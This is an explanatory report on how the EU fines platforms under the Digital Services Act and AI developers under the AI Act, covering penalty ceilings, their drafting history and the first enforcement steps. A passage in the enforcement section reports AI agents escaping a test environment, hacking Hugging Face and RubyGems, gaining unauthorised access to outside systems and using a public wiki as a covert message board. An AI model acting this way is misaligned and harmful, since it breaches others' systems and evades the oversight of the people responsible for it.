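X is contesting the fine but has promised changes. In July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan to improve the advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop using its terms of service to ban them from collecting that data automatically. The national regulators on the Board had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several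 points and gave X six months, so X's compliance can be judged in early 2027. The plan does not cover the checkmarks, for which the Commission had set a separate deadline.

Temu called its fine "disproportionate", according to Shopifreaks' *European Commission fines Temu $232M under Digital Services Act* (2026). It had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan. AliExpress also objected to the size of its fine and said it planned to appeal, according to Oelofse's *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (2026). It complained that the Commission had ignored improvements and commitments the company had already made, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). Its action plan was due on 20 October. It is unclear whether either company has paid or has changed its service enough to satisfy the Commission.

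### Objections from Washington

The day before the Commission fined X, US Vice President JD Vance wrote that the EU should not be "attacking American companies over garbage", according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Fines X $140M, Alleging Digital Services Act Violations*. He described the expected fine as punishment for X refusing to censor users. Later that month, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

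Republicans in Congress took up the same complaint. They released the full decision on X in January 2026, before the Commission had published it, according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* (2026). In *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused the Commission of using the DSA to suppress speech, including in the United States.

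The censorship charge fits this fine poorly. Two of the three breaches concerned access to information, and none consisted of leaving up posts that the Commission wanted removed. Critics argue more convincingly that the Commission's power over platforms could affect speech more generally, but that is an objection to other parts of the Act.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the General Court. It argued that the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The argument seems aimed at the Commission's decision to hold Musk and the American holding companies liable along with the Irish one. If the General Court agreed, it could limit whom the Commission can fine and whose turnover it can count. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier,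 replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make such laws and was enforcing them objectively.

There is no direct evidence that American pressure reduced X's fine. The Commission fined X 17 months after issuing preliminary findings, compared with ten months for Temu and about 13 for AliExpress, and both Chinese companies received larger fines. This could reflect caution towards Washington, but it could also be because X's case was the first, covered three separate breaches and involved a company with much less revenue than PDD or Alibaba. Relative to company revenue, X's fine may well have been the largest of the three if only X Holdings' revenue is counted.

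### ChatGPT comes under the DSA

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to receive this status, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI must comply with the resulting obligations from around the start of January 2027.

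OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT creates, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data. X, Temu and AliExpress were fined for breaching duties of this kind, and the same 6% ceiling applies to OpenAI. For every €10 billion of worldwide turnover, it could be fined up to €600 million for a breach of the DSA, compared with €300 million under the AI Act's 3% ceiling for providers of general-purpose AI models.

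## The AI Act's penalties: what was copied and what was changed

The 3% ceiling on fines for providers of general-purpose AI models was a late addition to the AI Act. The European Commission's draft of April 2021, published 19 months before ChatGPT was released, did not mention such models. It had three levels of fine, each pairing a percentage of turnover with a fixed amount, as the GDPR does. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament then adopted their own positions, and their negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023.

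| Text | Prohibited practices | Most other duties | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | 6% or €30 million | 4% or €20 million | 2% or €10 million |
| Council, December 2022 | 6% or €30 million | 4% or €20 million | 2% or €10 million |
| Parliament, June 2023 | 7% or €40 million | 2% or €10 million | 1% or €5 million |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | 7% or €35 million | 3% or €15 million | 1.5% or €7.5 million |
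| Final Article 99, 2024 | 7% or €35 million | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

The table leaves out some exceptions. The Commission's top level of fines also covered the quality of data used in high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or as safety parts in products. Parliament wanted a 4% ceiling for those data rules and for the rules on transparency towards businesses that use such systems. In the final Act, both fall under the 3% ceiling.

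### Where the numbers came from

The two lower levels of the 2021 draft are the GDPR's two levels, down to the euro. The top level was new, but it kept the same proportion between the percentage and the fixed amount:

- €30 million ÷ 6% = €500 million
- €20 million ÷ 4% = €500 million
- €10 million ÷ 2% = €500 million

At every level, the percentage limit exceeded the fixed limit at the same turnover as in the GDPR. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission called only for "effective, proportionate, and dissuasive penalties", and no public document seems to explain how the 6% or the later 7% was derived. We can therefore only infer that the drafters started from the GDPR's figures, though it is hard to think of another explanation.

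The final figures look like a compromise between the Council and Parliament. Each fixed amount is exactly halfway between their positions, as were the political agreement's 3% for most duties and 1.5% for misleading information. Parliament got its full percentage only for prohibited practices. Under the agreement, the percentage again exceeded the fixed amount above a turnover of €500 million at all three levels. The final text cut the 1.5% to 1% but kept the €7.5 million, so for misleading information the percentage now exceeds the fixed amount only above €750 million.

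Bargaining probably explains the ceiling on fines for model providers too. The Council's text capped fines for general-purpose AI at 4% of turnover, Parliament's capped fines for breaches of the equivalent duties at 2%, and the final Act set the cap at 3%. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy had proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, initially without sanctions.

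Under the GDPR, a developer that unlawfully trains a model on personal data could be fined up to 4% of turnover. The ceiling is oddly lower, at 3%, for breaches of the AI Act's extra duties for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says these duties concern dangers such as biological incidents and loss of control.

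### Borrowed wording

The wording is better evidence of borrowing than the figures are. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 99*, a copy of the amended text, lists ten factors for setting a fine. Seven have close counterparts in the GDPR's list, including "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided, directly or indirectly, from the infringement". The 2021 draft had only three factors, so most of the copying happened during the negotiations.

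The other three factors are the company's size and market share, fines already imposed for the same conduct under the AI Act, and fines already imposed for it under another law. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not list earlier breaches. An authority could still count them as an "other aggravating" factor, but a repeat offender has slightly more room to contest this.

A separate provision, Article 101, covers fines on model providers and resembles the DSA more than the GDPR. The Commission imposes the fine itself. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings, and it can fine only intentional or negligent conduct. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to weigh certain factors when fixing a "fine or periodic penalty payment", but gives it no power to impose a periodic penalty payment. The phrase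 is probably left over from a template.

Article 101 also sets no lower maximum fine for misleading answers. A model provider that gives the Commission incorrect information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, compared with 1% for other companies under Article 99.

### Small and medium-sized companies

Unlike the GDPR, Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) at the lower of its two figures. SMEs have fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or assets of at most €43 million.

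In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended part of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million. The stated reason was that companies outgrowing the SME category face similar administrative burdens. But the extension leaves out prohibited practices, so the maximum fine for these rises from €3.5 million for an SME with turnover of €50 million to €35 million once it outgrows the category.

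Article 101 has no relief for small companies at all. The next table compares a large developer with a small mid-cap.

| Ceiling for | Turnover of €20 billion | Turnover of €100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a model provider's duties (Article 101) | €600 million | €15 million |
| Breach of most duties for AI systems (Article 99) | €600 million | €3 million |
| Prohibited practice (Article 99) | €1.4 billion | €35 million |

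€15 million is 15% of the smaller company's annual turnover. Proportionality should keep an actual fine well below that, but a start-up that trains its own model is still more exposed than one that builds on someone else's.

### The AI Office's power over AI systems

The Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, from an AI system built on a model, such as ChatGPT. The Commission has always been solely responsible for enforcing the rules for models, while national authorities were to enforce most of the rules for systems. The Digital Omnibus transferred enforcement for two groups of systems to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models.

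The first group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer, or by another company in the same undertaking, such as ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app. It excludes systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The second group consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA. A national authority remains responsible for a chatbot that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model.

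The borrowing from the DSA is documented here in a recital of the European Parliament and Council's regulation, which cites the DSA's existing enforcement system as a reason for giving the Commission this role. A new Article 75b lets companies offer binding commitments, and Article 75c lets the AI Office impose the fines in Article 99 on the systems it supervises. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5%, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*. This limit copies the DSA's ambiguous wording about daily income and annual turnover.

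One company can therefore face two different ceilings. As the provider of a model, OpenAI faces a fine of at most 3% and no daily penalties. As the provider of ChatGPT, it faces the same ceiling for most breaches, but up to 7% if the system involves a prohibited practice, and daily penalties if OpenAI disobeys an order. The AI Office can also recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules.

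Mainstream developers once seemed unlikely to face the 7% ceiling, because the original prohibitions cover practices such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break this rule without intending to produce such material, if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator with weak filters could therefore expose a large developer to the 7% ceiling, though the breach would concern the system and not the model behind it.

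The same system may also fall under the DSA. Under the Digital Omnibus, the authorities are to take account of each other's fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. They may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which could slow the Commission down when it already holds useful evidence.

### Turnover as a measure of an AI developer

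Turnover is a poor measure of the size of a company whose investors are paying for future growth. A fine decided in December 2026 would be based on 2025 turnover. The figures below are approximate, and the valuations come from funding rounds in early 2026.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | 3% ceiling | 7% ceiling | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $390 million | $910 million | $852 billion |
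| Anthropic | $4.5 billion | $135 million | $315 million | $380 billion |

For both companies the 3% ceiling is less than 0.05% of the valuation. A higher valuation since then would make the percentage smaller still.

A second problem is that the maximum fine can rise sharply when a company is growing fast. By February 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year, three times its revenue for 2025. Moving a decision from late 2026 to January 2027 would change the base year from 2025 to 2026, so the Commission could raise the maximum fine several times over by waiting a few weeks.

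Economists criticise competition fines for the mismatch between a company's turnover and what it gains from a breach, and this mismatch is especially wide for AI developers. A company that skips a safety evaluation may release its model a month earlier than a rival. Much of the benefit would show up in its market position and the price of its shares, and very little in the previous year's sales. A developer with billions from investors but almost no customers could be fined at most €15 million. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising, so its 3% ceiling is about $12 billion, some 30 times OpenAI's for the same breach.

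The obvious alternatives to turnover have worse defects. A fine based on profit would be zero for OpenAI, which spent about $8 billion more than it took in during 2025. A private company's valuation depends on what a few investors agreed to in the last funding round, and it can fall by half before a court hears the appeal. Turnover at least rises as the company grows. A loss-making company also has to pay any fine out of money it raised for computing power and staff, so the fine may hurt more than its size relative to the company's valuation suggests.

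A much higher fixed amount for providers of the most advanced models might be a better fix. Few companies can afford to train such a model, so the amount would not need to suit a small business, and it would not depend on the previous year's sales. Even the current maximum of 3% looks too low to deter a well-funded developer that expects a large gain from an early release.

### What authorities can fine now

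Model providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

| Duties | Highest ceiling | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 7% | August 2025 |
| Ban on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 7% | 2 December 2026 |
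| General-purpose AI models | 3% | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 3% | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit | 3% | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | 3% | 2 August 2028 |

Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The exemption for high-risk systems is broader, since those already on the market when the duties start to apply must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore sell an unchanged hiring tool for years without risking a fine under these rules. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

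National enforcement has also started slowly. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight had done so by March 2026.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The Office also asked providers of the most advanced models how they manage large-scale risks. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly those not already in informal contact with the AI Office. One set of questions concerned safety and security, the other copyright and transparency.

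OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny after July, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations' computer systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

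A fine over the incidents themselves would face two legal obstacles. First, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin think this exemption covers the companies' tests. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's servers is plainly operating in those conditions. Second, the Hugging Face attack happened before 2 August, and EU law does not normally allow a penalty that was not yet in force when the breach occurred.

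The companies' later conduct may be easier to punish. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI reported one in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. But a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had filed no formal report on an attack in May on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. An incomplete answer to one of the Commission's requests would be a simpler case, since Article 101 makes that a breach in itself.

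No fine under the AI Act was publicly known by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, because the powers had begun only four months earlier and the fastest DSA fine took 19 months from the opening of formal proceedings. The rules for proceedings under the AI Act took effect only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Staffing may slow the work further. The AI Office had 140 staff in June, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does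 the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

### Withdrawal and recall

The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its provider to withdraw or recall it. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen. Pour Demain and other campaigners have since urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, including fines and removal from the market.

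For a large developer, losing the European market would soon cost more than the maximum fine. If the company with €20 billion in turnover earns a quarter of it in the EU, it would lose about €14 million in sales a day, and the loss would exceed the €600 million ceiling after about six weeks. The company could end the loss by fixing the problem, which gives it a reason to act quickly that a fine for past conduct does not.

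But the Commission will find such an order hard to use. European businesses have built these models into their own products, and withdrawal would harm them too. If a provider refused to obey, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of turnover under Article 101 but could not add a daily penalty. It could put more pressure on a chatbot's provider, because Article 75c allows daily penalties for systems. A recall would achieve least against a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are free to download, since the provider cannot delete other people's copies.
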